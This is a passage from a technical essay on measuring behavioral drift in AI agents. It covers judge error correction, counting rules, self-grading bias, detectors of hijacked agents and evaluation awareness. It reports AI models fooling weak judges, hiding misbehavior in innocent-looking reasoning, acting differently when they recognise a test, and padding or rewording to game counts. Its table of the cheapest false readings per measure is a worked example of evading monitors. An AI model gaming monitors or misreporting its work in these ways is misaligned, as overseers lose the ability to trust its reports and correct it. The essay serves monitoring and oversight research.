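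A better test comes from a weakness that Kaplan found in the judge. Some replies misunderstood the question, for instance by answering as if it were about the user, and the judge still had to put them into one of the categories. Kaplan recalculated the results without these replies:

| Comparison on self-interest | All replies | Without replies that took no position |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning off: 75% harmful vs. correct advice | −30.4 | −27.5 |
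| Llama: risky vs. prudent financial advice | −41.2 | −47.0 |
| Qwen, reasoning on: risky vs. prudent financial advice | −6.1 | −4.5 |
| Qwen, reasoning off: correct advice vs. original model | +5.0 | +2.5 |
| Original Qwen: later server vs. first server | −2.8 | −0.3 |

In the last three rows, the 95% interval excluded zero when all replies were counted but included it after the unclear ones were removed. The last row is the most informative because both readings come from the same unmodified model, and the apparent drift almost disappears. Removing replies also changes which answers are left to compare, so this isn't a clean measurement of f. Still, it suggests that a fixed judge's errors cancel well enough to trust a 30-point change but not a 5-point one.

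### Measuring and correcting the judge's errors

To find s and f, people have to label a sample of the transcripts that the judge has labelled. Rearranging the formula then gives an estimate of the true rate:

p = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

The sample has to include transcripts the judge did not flag, or the human labelers will never see the cases it missed. To measure drift, they also need a separate sample from each period, since s or f may have changed. This takes many labels when bad sessions are rare. At a true rate of 5%, people have to label about 1,000 sessions to find 50 bad ones.

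The estimates of s and f are uncertain too, and Feng and colleagues include that uncertainty in the result. Their method tests whether a model's failure rate is below a limit α. First they convert the limit into the rate the judge would report at that point, α′ = f + (s − f)α. Then they subtract a safety margin, so the model passes only if the judge's observed rate is below

α′ − 1.645 × √[ α′(1 − α′)/n + α²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − α)²f(1 − f)/n₀ ]

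Here n is the number of transcripts the judge labelled, n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of bad and good transcripts in the human-labelled sample, and 1.645 limits the risk of passing an unsafe model to about 5%. Suppose the limit is 10% and the judge has labelled 10,000 sessions. People have labelled 50 bad sessions and 450 good ones. The judge caught 40 of the bad sessions and wrongly flagged 9 of the good ones. The converted limit is 9.8%, but the agent passes only if the observed rate is below 8.4%. If s and f were known exactly, the cutoff would be 9.3%. Most of the margin comes from estimating s and f from only 500 human labels, so having the judge read another 10,000 sessions would hardly reduce it.

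Sometimes the human labels would do better on their own. Feng and colleagues prove that, with large samples, adding the judge makes the test more powerful only if

(s − f)² > [ α²s(1 − s)/p + (1 − α)²f(1 − f)/(1 − p) ] / [ p(1 − p) ]

For the same judge and limit, the condition holds if the agent's true failure rate is 8% but not if it is 5%. At 5%, the company would learn more by estimating the failure rate directly from its human labels than by using them to correct the judge.

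Correcting one judge's errors doesn't show how much the result depends on the choice of judge. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judges rate the safety of 141 replies, using several versions of the prompt. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average rating, and judges' disagreements over particular replies added 16.7%. Standard errors that ignored these sources of variation were 53% to 70% too small in Messing's safety and political-ideology data.

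More data can make a confidence interval less likely to contain the true value, because the interval narrows around one judge's answer, whether or not that answer is typical. In Messing's simulations with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare pairs of chatbot replies, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 78% of the time at 2,000 comparisons.

This is compatible with Kaplan's finding that the judge contributed little noise, because Kaplan ran one judge twice, whereas Messing compared different judges. Messing also found that repeat runs of one judge added very little noise, so a judge can be consistent with itself and still disagree with other judges.

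Messing's percentages don't apply directly to drift, because a frozen judge that is always stricter than others is equally strict in both periods. Disagreements between judges about particular kinds of session can still matter if the mix of sessions changes. Using several judges reduces this risk. In Messing's safety data, three judges with three prompts each cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. A company using this method to monitor drift has to freeze all three judges.

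### What judges can't agree on

Judges are less reliable when the question is why an agent did something. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, studied agents that went beyond what a task authorized, for example by searching a manager's mailbox to improve an email. They gave three model judges 600 such sessions and asked about the first unauthorized action. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

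κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is how often the judges agreed, and Pₑ is how often they would have agreed by chance if each label kept its overall frequency. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Kappa was 0.085 on the reasons for the failure, so a company that used these labels to track changes in its agent's motives would mostly be tracking differences between judges.

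On another question, whether the action helped with the task, the judges agreed 92.4% of the time, but kappa was only 0.045. Nearly all the actions got the same label, so chance alone would have produced about 92% agreement. A high agreement rate on a rare behavior is therefore weak evidence that a judge can recognize it. A low kappa doesn't prove that the judges were wrong either, because they had few exceptions on which to show that they could tell the cases apart. A sample with more rare cases would be a better test.

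Cao and colleagues treat these labels as exploratory and don't use them to calculate drift rates. They detected each unauthorized action with a fixed rule that compared the tool's name and arguments with a list of forbidden calls.

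## Which measures survive the drift they are meant to detect

A measure of drift fails when whatever changes the agent's behavior also changes the measure. It may then miss real drift, just as a steel ruler heated in an oven with a steel bar can't show how much the bar expands, because both get longer. It may also indicate drift that never happened.

How well each measure works therefore depends on what changed:

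| What changed | Count | Self-report | Self-grading | Fixed judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's weights | Reliable, unless new wording escapes the rule | Sometimes changes with the behavior | Unreliable, because the grader changes too | Reliable for large changes |
| Its reasoning setting | Reliable | No evidence that it works | Unreliable if the grader uses the same setting | Reliable |
| Its tools or log format | Unreliable until someone updates the rule | May just repeat the new prompt | Better in a separate session | Mostly reliable |
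| A long session or memory notes | Reliable at the same stage of a session | Context colors the answer, or the evidence is missing | Better in a separate session | Reliable |
| Only the mix of work | False alarm, unless split by task | Little affected | Possible false alarm | Possible false alarm |
| Only the judge | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | False alarm or missed drift |

In the last two rows the agent hasn't drifted, but the figures can still move.

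### Changes to the agent and its settings

A counting rule runs outside the model, so new weights can't alter it. Self-grading can change with the weights, which is how the fault in the earlier example could double while the self-graded rate fell slightly. Self-report is less predictable. Vaugrante and colleagues' fine-tuned models revised their self-ratings, but some of Weckauff and colleagues' fine-tuned models still called themselves aligned. A frozen judge keeps its own weights, but small changes in its figures are still hard to trust.

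A lower reasoning setting can change a model's behavior a lot without changing its weights. Kaplan's medical model, for example, drifted by 1 point with reasoning on and 30 with it off. Counts and fixed judges can both detect this kind of change if they use sessions from the setting that customers have. An agent that reviews its own work at the lower setting may also review it less carefully. On self-report, Claude wrote in its note on Vanik's logs that it couldn't tell from the inside how deeply it was thinking.

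A new prompt can change both an agent's behavior and its self-report. If an engineer deletes the instruction to run the tests, the bug-fixing agent may test less and stop claiming that it always tests, so its self-report would change in the same direction as its behavior. But if the instruction stays and the agent ignores it, the agent will probably still claim that it always tests.

Counts can change over a long session even when the agent has not drifted. An agent reads many files early on and can then edit them without opening them again, so reads per edit may fall as the session goes on. Engineers can account for this by comparing each hour of a session with the same hour of other sessions.

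### Where to ask

An engineer can question the agent in the session that may have drifted, where the context influences its answers, or in a new session, which has no record of what the agent did.

The choice of conversation also matters for grading. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models rate code patches and other actions, either in the conversation that had produced them or in a new one where the action appeared in a user's message. For code repairs, the ratings' AUROC for separating patches that passed the tests from those that failed was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when the model rated its patch in the next turn, and 0.89 when it did so in the same reply. Rating in the original conversation raised scores more for incorrect code than for correct code.

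Some of the differences were extreme. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, and 0 in the conversation where the leak had happened. In another test, the bias made models five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed malicious instructions planted in the code. Simply telling a model that it had written the patch had little effect, and larger reasoning budgets didn't consistently help. The bias was much weaker for actions by another model or a person. A company that tests its self-grader on stored examples may therefore overestimate how well it works.

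If the agent always grades its work in the same kind of session, this bias doesn't create drift by itself. But it makes the agent miss more of its bad work, so a real change in quality moves the scores less. And if a harness update moves the review from a separate session into the working one, the scores will rise even though the work is the same.

Questioning a copy of the session, as Ding and colleagues did, keeps the questions from affecting the agent's later work, but the context still influences the answers. An engineer could instead paste the transcript into a new session. The model can then serve as a fixed judge of its own earlier work if only the session or the memory notes changed, but if the weights changed, the altered model is still grading itself.

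The engineer could also find out without asking the agent, by adding a harmless instruction to the prompt, such as addressing the user by a nickname, and counting the replies that follow it. A falling rate would show that the agent was losing track of at least one instruction. A steady rate would be weaker evidence, since an agent can remember a nickname and still forget to run the tests.

### When only the work changes

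Suppose a coding agent reads 8 files for every edit that adds a feature and 1 for every edit that fixes formatting. (The numbers are invented.) Its habits never change, but its customers start to ask for different work:

| Kind of edit | Reads per edit | Share of edits, first period | Share of edits, second period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 8 | 80% | 14% |
| Formatting | 1 | 20% | 86% |
| **Overall reads per edit** | | **6.6** | **2.0** |

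The overall ratio falls by 70% although the agent does each kind of work exactly as before. The ratios before and after the fall are the two from Vanik's logs, so a fall of that size doesn't by itself prove that an agent has changed. Few real workloads shift this far, but a smaller shift could explain part of a decline.

A change in the mix of work can also hide drift. Suppose half the edits are for features at first, and the agent reads 4.5 files per edit overall. Later it reads only 6 files per feature edit, but features now make up 70% of the edits. The overall ratio is still 4.5, so a monitor that tracks only that ratio misses the drift.

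Splitting the count by task solves both problems. The change in the overall ratio has two parts:

change = Σ wₖ(r′ₖ − rₖ) + Σ (w′ₖ − wₖ)r′ₖ

Here wₖ is the share of edits on task k in the first period, rₖ is the number of reads per edit on that task, and the marked symbols are the same quantities in the second period. The first sum is the change in behavior and the second is the change in the work. In the first example, the sums are 0 and −4.6. In the second, they are −1.0 and +1.0, so the drift is visible again.

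The task labels have to come from outside the agent, such as from a customer's ticket. If the agent labels its own work, an update could change the labels along with the behavior. Labels based on what the agent did, such as how many files it edited, have the same problem. Repository names are a cruder substitute, but they are easy to get. Since June 2026, Claude Code has let companies attach labels such as team or repository to its usage metrics, according to Anthropic's *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026* (2026).

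Splitting also helps when drift affects only one kind of work. Li simulated a mild drop in quality confined to one topic and monitored it with a cheap judge on every item and a stronger judge on a sample. Tracking each topic separately detected the drop, while pooling all the topics at the same sampling rates never did, even when the stronger judge scored 30% of the items. Splitting leaves less data per group and requires more tests, so a company should split by a few broad kinds of work, not dozens.

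The other remedy is to give the agent the same set of tasks every week, so that neither the mix nor the difficulty changes. But fixed tasks measure the agent only under the conditions in which they run. They usually start in a fresh session, without the idle periods and old notes that real sessions have, and the software may differ too. Anthropic had trouble reproducing the bug that deleted its agent's reasoning, partly because a separate server experiment was running only inside the company. It has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code. Fixed tasks and live counts therefore cover different failures, and a company should run both if it can afford to.

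### When the tools or the wording change

A counting rule depends on tool names that the harness's developer can change. In April 2026, the macOS and Linux versions of Claude Code dropped two search tools, Glob and Grep, and let the agent search through its general command tool, Bash. Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026) lists this among minor improvements. A count of Grep calls would have fallen to zero on those machines while the agent searched as much as before. The same notes include a higher default effort for some subscribers, so a user could have had a false sign of drift in the same week as a real change.

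An update in June could have distorted Vanik's count of edits to unread files. Claude Code used to require a separate read before an edit, but the update let the agent edit a file it had only viewed with a search command such as grep. An agent that searches instead of reading makes fewer reads per edit and more edits without a recorded read. Some of that change may reflect a real drop in how much the agent sees before editing, because a search can show only the matching lines. The engineers would have to count both reads and searches and check how much of each file the agent saw.

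Logs can also change while the tools stay the same, as when visible thinking disappeared from Claude Code's logs in March. In other cases the model does change, but the count misidentifies which habit changed. Willison (2026), in *Better Models*, relays a report from a developer working on Pi, another coding harness. Newer Claude models, including Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, sometimes added invented fields to their edit requests, which older Claude models didn't do. The edit itself was usually right, but Pi rejected the request and asked the model to try again. If one edit in five needs a second request, an agent that reads 6 files per finished edit will show only 5 reads per edit request. Counting finished edits instead of requests avoids this error, and counting rejected requests reveals the actual drift, which a judge that read only the final code would miss.

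A rule that matches phrases can miss new wording, as Vanik's stop hook could have. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) compares repeated answers by the words they share, and describes the result as a conservative lower bound on change in behavior. It is not a lower bound, because although the measure can understate change, it can also overstate it when two answers mean the same thing in different words.

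To limit these failures, engineers can record the harness version with every session and rerun each new rule on the old logs. They can also prevent unannounced changes to the harness. The June update lets companies set a minimum and maximum version of Claude Code, and versions outside that range will not start.

### Detectors faced with unfamiliar tools

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) measured how new tools affect detectors based on counts. A hijacked agent has read planted instructions, for instance in an email, and follows them instead of the user's. The researchers trained detectors on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic sessions, then hid some tools' names during testing.

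One detector used ten general features, such as the number of calls and the variety of tools, without any tool names. A second added the number of calls to each tool, and a third added the order of the calls. The false-alarm rates come from thresholds that the researchers had fixed during training:

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, none known | False alarms, all known | False alarms, none known |
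|---|---|---|---|---|
| General features | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
| With tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
| With tool order | 0.936 | 0.674 | 5% | 74% |

The most detailed detector performed best with familiar tools and worst with unfamiliar ones. Tool counts still helped when 78% of calls went to known tools, but not when only 48% did. The cause was mostly technical. When every tool was new, the second detector's input was zero for each tool it knew, which was rare in training and which its formula treated as a sign of attack. Hiding tool names at random during training largely fixed this. With that change, the detector that used tool order kept a false alarm rate between 5% and 7%, but its AUROC still fell from 0.943 to 0.794.

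The researchers then tried the detectors on AgentDojo, a second benchmark with mostly different tools. Every detector trained on AgentDrift scored between 0.47 and 0.52 there, no better than guessing. The same kinds of detector scored 0.74 or higher when trained on AgentDojo, so the task was learnable.

AlignmentCheck, a published prompt for checking with a language model whether each action serves the user's request, did much better. It scored 0.93 on AgentDojo with each of two models, neither of which had been trained on the benchmark's sessions for this purpose. Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, though, so the score may be optimistic. Its performance also depended partly on tool names. When the researchers hid all the names in AgentDrift, the prompt's score with a Llama model fell from 0.856 to 0.765.

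This is good evidence that a judge works better on new tools than a detector trained on tool counts. But the judge's error rate varied widely. When run on Claude Sonnet 5.5, the prompt flagged 3.8% of the harmless sessions in AgentDojo and 31.3% of the sessions without an attack in AgentDrift, about a quarter of which were designed to look suspicious. If a company's work shifted from the first kind to the second, its flagged share would rise eightfold even if no sessions were hijacked. Fixed judges therefore need a separate false-alarm rate for each kind of work too.

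The audit is less informative about slow drift, because a hijacking is sudden and these detectors examine one session at a time. If 2% of sessions are hijacked, fewer than one in ten of the Llama version's alarms on AgentDojo would be real. That is a serious problem for someone looking for hijacked sessions, but a drift monitor compares rates between periods, so false alarms cancel if their rate stays constant. An ordinary count also has no trained formula that can turn missing tools into evidence of attack. It just misses those tools, which is easier to notice and repair.

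### Token statistics and disturbed conversations

Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, compared a counted statistic directly with semantic measures. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, played a student in long conversations with three larger models as teachers. The statistic is the share of information that the parts of a conversation have in common:

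P = MI(S, A; S′) / [H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)]

S is the conversation so far, A is the student's reply and S′ is the teacher's next message. H is entropy, a measure in bits of how varied the tokens are. MI is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing S and A reduces the uncertainty about S′. If the three entropies were 7, 6 and 6 bits and the mutual information were 4 bits, P would be 4/(7 + 6 + 6), or about 0.21. P can't exceed 0.5.

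After 30 normal turns, the researchers inserted contradictions, changes of topic or irrelevant remarks at five fixed points. P and a related statistic detected the disturbance in all nine trials of each condition. They were as reliable as a judge model and a measure of similarity in meaning, and needed much less computing. But P was significantly correlated with the judge's scores in only 15 of 34 conditions, compared with 29 of 34 for similarity in meaning, so it isn't a substitute for a judge of quality.

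The perfect detection rate is also less impressive than it sounds. The examples suggest that the inserted remarks were part of the teacher's messages. If so, they were direct inputs to the formula, and P could have changed even if the student had replied normally.

The experiment didn't test slow drift, which would be difficult to detect using P. S contains everything said so far, so its entropy can change just because the conversation gets longer. A gradual decline in the student would be hard to separate from that trend.

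A second experiment came closer to a lasting change, though its changes were also sudden. The researchers trained software to control a simulated running robot, froze the software, and then added noise, an outside force or stronger gravity. A combination of P and three related statistics detected 89% of the changes, against 44% for the robot's reward, and typically did so in less than a quarter of the time. Part of that lead may be false alarms, because four statistics have more chances than one to cross a threshold by accident.

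### An alarm that reads the user's prompts

*Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a plugin for Claude Code that warns of drift without access to the model's weights. The plugin uses an embedding model, which turns a sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. It compares each user message with 25 example sentences of good practice and 35 of bad practice. The score is the average similarity to the three closest good examples minus the average similarity to the three closest bad ones, and a low score triggers a warning to the agent.

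On 100 prompts that Wang wrote, the score separated good from bad with an area under the curve of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for simple keyword matching. The figure rose to 0.92 after Wang added examples based on the prompts that the system got wrong. The abstract also gives 0.83 for prompts from real sessions, but Wang writes later in the paper that those results are still to come.

A larger problem is that the plugin scores what the user asks, not what the agent does. The score would change if customers began to phrase their requests differently, but not if the bug-fixing agent stopped running its tests while the requests stayed the same. Wang found that changing the form of the example sentences, from general maxims to concrete first-person statements, raised the area under the curve from 0.51 to 0.79. Automatic messages from the harness could also trigger alerts, and Wang estimates that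 filtering out these messages removed about 80% of the false alerts.

Wang also tested whether the warnings changed what models did. Across six models and 120 pairs of replies, a judge's average safety score rose from 0.83 to 0.84, which is within the noise. Only resistance to inventing past agreements clearly improved. Wang hasn't yet followed real users over time, so *Nautilus Compass* provides no evidence about slow drift. A company could apply the same embedding model to the agent's replies instead, but that would be a new fixed judge whose errors someone would have to measure.

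### When the measures disagree

Because the measures fail for different reasons, a disagreement between them can help locate the cause. Suppose the bug-fixing agent's testing rate falls from 92% to 62%, but this time the fixed judge labels 90% of sessions as verified in both months. In June, the judge must have labeled at least 28% of sessions, or 140 out of 500, as verified even though they contain no matching test command. Reading 30 of those sessions is far more informative than reading 30 chosen at random.

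If the agent ran the tests under a new command name, the counting rule has failed. If it checked its work in some other way, its behavior has changed, perhaps harmlessly. If it only claimed to have run the tests, the judge is making mistakes and the count is right. The judge's answers can also stay steady because its question was too easy or too broad, as when Kaplan's judge found nothing wrong with a model that had begun to leave questions unanswered.

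Now suppose the judge's figure falls while the testing rate holds at 92%. The agent may be running tests that don't cover the change, or the judge may have become stricter. If the current judge also gives the March transcripts lower marks than they first received, the judge has changed. Li's method automates this check with human-labelled anchors. However, if the main monitor and the anchors both raise an alarm within the waiting period, the method always attributes the drop to the judge, even when a real decline coincides with a judge update.

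Old transcripts can also reveal a change in how an agent grades itself. The March and June agents each gave their own sessions 8 out of 10. If the June agent gives the March sessions 9.5, then the work has become worse by the June agent's standard, even though the self-grades were equal. This check works even if the March model no longer exists.

An unchanged self-report is no reason to doubt a count that has changed, since self-reports often stay the same after real changes in behavior. If the self-report changes but the count doesn't, the engineer should first check whether the prompt has changed, then look for a related behavior that nobody has been counting.

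Fixed tasks and live sessions can also disagree, as they did at Anthropic in the spring of 2026. Such a disagreement often suggests a problem with the harness or the conditions of use. The bug that deleted the agent's reasoning also stopped the system from reusing stored input, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. A count of reused tokens per request might have revealed the fault without anyone judging the quality of the code.

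Agreement between measures also needs checking, because they can share a source of error. A self-report and a self-grade both come from the agent's weights, so their agreement is little extra evidence. A count and a fixed judge are more independent, but both usually rely on the same log. If an update stops the harness from recording test commands, the count of those commands will fall and the judge will probably mark more sessions as unverified, even though the agent still runs every test.

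## How each measure can be gamed

The failures described so far were accidents, such as an update that changed the grader along with the agent, or a harness that renamed a tool. A measure can also fail because somebody wants a good reading. Training can reward the model for whatever improves the number, a developer can adjust the harness until the number improves, or a model that detects a test can behave differently until the test ends. The first two can produce false readings even if the model does not detect that it is being measured.

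### Two laws about measures under pressure

In the 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the money supply because its growth had moved together with spending and prices. The relationship then broke down. *goodharts law* (2018) reposts the economist Charles Goodhart's account of discussing this at a 1975 conference in Sydney, where he said that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" when people start using it to control something. Goodhart meant this as an offhand remark, based only on a few observations, and was surprised when people took it seriously.

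The psychologist Donald Campbell described a further effect in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). He wrote that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was school testing. When scores become the goal of teaching, they become a worse measure of what pupils know, and the teaching suffers too.

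If a company rewards a coding agent for reads per edit, Goodhart's law predicts that the ratio will stop tracking careful work. Campbell's law predicts that the work itself may also get worse, because the agent will spend time opening files to raise the ratio.

The report that benvanik posted suggests monitoring the stop hook's firing rate across all Claude Code users as an early warning of falling quality. That might work as long as nobody trains the agent to lower the rate. An agent rewarded for a low rate could bring it to zero by stopping just as early but using different words.

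### What a false reading costs

Suppose the bug-fixing agent skips its tests. The table lists the easiest way to make each measure still show no problem, in order of increasing difficulty.

| Measure | Cheapest false reading | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | "I always run the tests" | Write one sentence |
| Self-grading | 8 out of 10 | Write one number |
| Phrase count | "That ought to fix it" instead of "this should work now" | Use a synonym |
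| Fixed judge | A closing message that describes thorough checks | Write a paragraph that convinces this judge |
| Action count | A test command that covers nothing relevant | Perform the action, even if it achieves nothing |
| Outcome count | The repaired code passes tests the agent has never seen | Usually, fix the bug |

Training reinforces whatever earns a reward, and a model is more likely to stumble on an easy way to game a measure than a hard one. The bug-fixing agent already writes the false sentence without any reward, and Blandfort and Pawar found that models' answers about themselves tend to be flattering anyway.

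An action count is harder to fake than the model's answers about itself because the log contains a test command only if the harness ran one. This isn't true if the agent can edit its own log, so the company should store logs where the agent can't write to them. Developers can raise the count much more easily than the agent can, by having the harness run a test command after every edit. Customers benefit if that command runs the full test suite but not if it runs one trivial test, and in both cases the agent's habits are the same as before.

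### An agent rewarded for reading files

Suppose the company decides that its agent reads too little before it edits, and starts to reward reads per edit during training. Two very different agents could result. (The numbers are invented, though the ratios resemble those in Vanik's logs.)

| Per 100 edits | Before | After, reading more carefully | After, padding the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read | 200 | 660 | 660 |
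| Reads per edit | 2.0 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Reads of the edited file or files linked to it | 180 | 600 | 180 |
| Edits to a file the agent had not read | 34 | 6 | 34 |

The agent in the last column pads its reads by opening the license, the readme and other short files unrelated to the bug, so it has as many reads per edit as the careful agent. The number of edits to unread files reveals the padding, because opening the license doesn't familiarize the agent with the file it is about to change. The number of linked files read (those that the edited file uses, that use it or that test it) also reveals it. A second measure is useful if a real improvement would change it but the easiest way to fake one would not.

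The agent could also raise the ratio by making fewer edits. With 10 reads and 5 edits, it scores 2.0. If it replaces three of those edits with one rewrite of the whole file, which doesn't count as an edit in the ratio, the same 10 reads give a score of 5.0. Checking the share of changes that are whole-file rewrites can expose this, since that share rises from zero to a third.

If the company starts to reward the second measure as well, the agent may learn to open the target file and look at a single line. The company could then count how much of the edited passage the agent had seen. Each new measure makes faking harder, but a measure that the company rewards is no longer an independent check on the others, so at least one has to stay out of the reward. A developer can cause the same problem without training, for instance by telling the agent to read at least six files before each edit.

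### A hook that corrects what it counts

Vanik built his stop hook to keep the agent working, and the count of violations was a by-product. But each correction could also change the behavior that the hook counted. A lower count might mean that the agent had improved and worked longer after being corrected, or that it still stopped early but used words that the hook didn't match.

He could have separated the measurement from the correction by having the hook silently record matches in a random tenth of sessions and let the agent stop. The silent sessions would show how often the agent tried to stop early when nothing corrected it. Comparing the total work done in the two groups would show whether the correction helped. Some work in the silent sessions would go unfinished.

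### What training does to words

Training has already produced false readings on the measures that are easier to collect. In the Llama 3 8B experiment described earlier, one version learned to describe itself as safe while still writing insecure code. Training can also make written reasoning misleading. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker and colleagues (2025) penalized a model during training whenever a monitor caught it misbehaving. According to Kaplan's summary, the model kept misbehaving but wrote reasoning that looked innocent.

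Surface features can fool judge models. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes a model trained to write sentences of exact lengths, with a weak judge model checking the result. The judge was bad at counting words, and the model learned to put "(12)" after a sentence that wasn't 12 words long. During training, the judge caught fewer and fewer of the failures, though a simple program that counted the words would have caught them all.

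Training can also fix the tested behavior without fixing the rest. Kaplan cites an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which a model had become broadly misaligned after learning to cheat on coding tasks. Further safety training with chat-style prompts made it look aligned in chat tests, but it was still misaligned when it worked as an agent, which a monitor using only chat questions would have missed.

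None of these results requires an intention to deceive. The reward favored certain outputs, and the models came to produce them more often.

### Models that recognize a test

A model can only behave differently in tests if it can tell them apart from real use, an ability known as evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and others from real use, and asked which were which. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing, and in each closed-source family the newest model did best. The paper treats these scores as an upper limit on what models would notice without being asked, and it did not measure whether models act on what they notice.

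Many developers count how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Like any phrase count, this misses awareness that the model doesn't put into words. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two versions of Claude. Asked after an interaction whether it had been a test, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of interactions in which the model raised the possibility on its own fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Someone who counted mentions would have concluded that awareness had dropped by about four-fifths, when by the other measure it had more than tripled.

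Donnelly and colleagues then trained a model to stop mentioning tests and to add a special symbol to its answer when it recognized one. On a set of exam questions, the model said the question looked like a test in 17% of sampled replies, half as often as the original model, yet the symbol appeared in 99.7% of its answers. None of the methods they tried for reading the model's activations reliably predicted when the symbol would appear. What ordinary models say about tests is also a poor guide to their internal state. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) tested six open models and found correlations no higher than 0.19 between an internal signal of being tested and explicit statements about it.

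Developers already face pressure to lower this phrase count. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because its output contained so many statements that it was being tested. If approval comes to require a low rate of such statements, the easiest way to meet the requirement is with a model that doesn't mention tests.

### Whether recognition changes behavior

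Recognizing a test matters for drift only if it affects what the model does, and the evidence on this conflicts. According to Donnelly and colleagues, Knecht and colleagues (2026) added statements about being tested to open models' reasoning, or removed them, and found at most small effects on the answers. Schoen and colleagues (2025) made similar changes and found that the changes altered how often models took covert actions.

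Changing a model's activations sometimes has larger effects. A talk published by FAR.AI, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes tests in which Anthropic suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 related to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. But recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* that models sometimes complied more readily with harmful requests when the consequences didn't seem real.

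These findings may be compatible. Knecht and colleagues changed what the models said about tests, and since statements and internal signals are only weakly related, a model could still recognize a test after it stopped mentioning it. But suppressing a feature for suspicious content might also make a model less cautious in general, so the Sonnet result doesn't prove that recognizing the test was preventing the misbehavior.

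Kaplan checked whether recognizing a test affected the model's measured drift. Two judges rated the questions 6 out of 7 on average for how much they looked like a test, and the self-interest questions that looked most like tests showed no more or less drift than the others. This is mildly reassuring, but if nearly all the questions were recognizable, comparing them could reveal little. The condition in which the model mentioned tests most often, on 75% of questions, also showed no drift. This result is consistent with recognition having no effect, but also with the model behaving well because it recognized the test.

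Suppose recognition does matter. The measured rate on a fixed set of test tasks is then

measured rate = r × a + (1 − r) × b

where r is the share of tasks the agent recognizes as tests, a is how often it shows the behavior on those tasks, and b is how often it does so on the others. Let the bug-fixing agent run its tests in 95% of the tasks it recognizes and 62% of the rest. If r rises from 12.5% to 45.5%, as it did between the two versions of Claude, the measured rate rises from 66% to 77%. The company sees an improvement of 11 points, while customers still get 62%.

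### Knowing which behavior counts

It makes a much larger difference if a model knows what the test measures. In Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues' *HarvestBench* (2026), models drive tractors on a simulated farm. When an animal blocks the way, the model can drive over it without penalty or swerve, which usually uses a little more fuel. According to the prompt, the crew is scored on harvest, teamwork and morality, but the prompt doesn't mention the animals. A program counts how many animals the model drives over.

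| What the prompt disclosed | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the test nor the count | 19.0% | 7.5% |
| That this was an evaluation | 10.1% | 5.8% |
| That treatment of animals was scored | 0.6% | 0.4% |

When Sonnet was told only that it was in an evaluation, it drove over about half as many of the animals it met, while Haiku's small change was within the noise. When the prompt named the behavior, both models almost stopped driving over animals. This supports keeping a count unannounced, but it isn't clear evidence of gaming, because naming the animals also told the models what the operator wanted, and they may simply have been obeying. Either way, a drift monitor that announces its count in the prompt measures how the agent behaves when reminded.

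Counting behavior can also reveal that a model recognizes a test, even if it never mentions it. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to add type hints, a kind of label in Python code, more often in tests than in real use. After they suppressed every detectable mention of testing in the models' reasoning, one model still used type hints 7% more often in tests, and in a smaller model the gap was 65.3%.

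### Training models to confess

OpenAI's work on confessions is the best reply to the objection that self-reports are too easy to fake to be trusted. After a model answers, it receives a system message telling it to list what a good answer should have achieved and report whether its own answer did so. A judge rewards this confession only for honesty, and nothing the model admits changes the reward for the original answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it.

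Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is then the easiest way to earn the second reward, even when the judge can be fooled. For example, a model might have a 10% chance of solving a coding task and a 50% chance of passing it by a trick, so the trick earns more reward on average. If denying the trick would also fool the confession judge half the time, an honest confession earns more than a denial as long as it convinces the judge more than half the time. It probably will, since the model can show how the trick worked.

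The experiment with sentence lengths supports this. The same weak judge graded both the answers and the confessions. As the model learned to fool the judge with false word counts, its confessions became more accurate, until almost 100% were right. Apparently, a weak judge can confirm a miscounted sentence that the model points out, even if it can't find one on its own.

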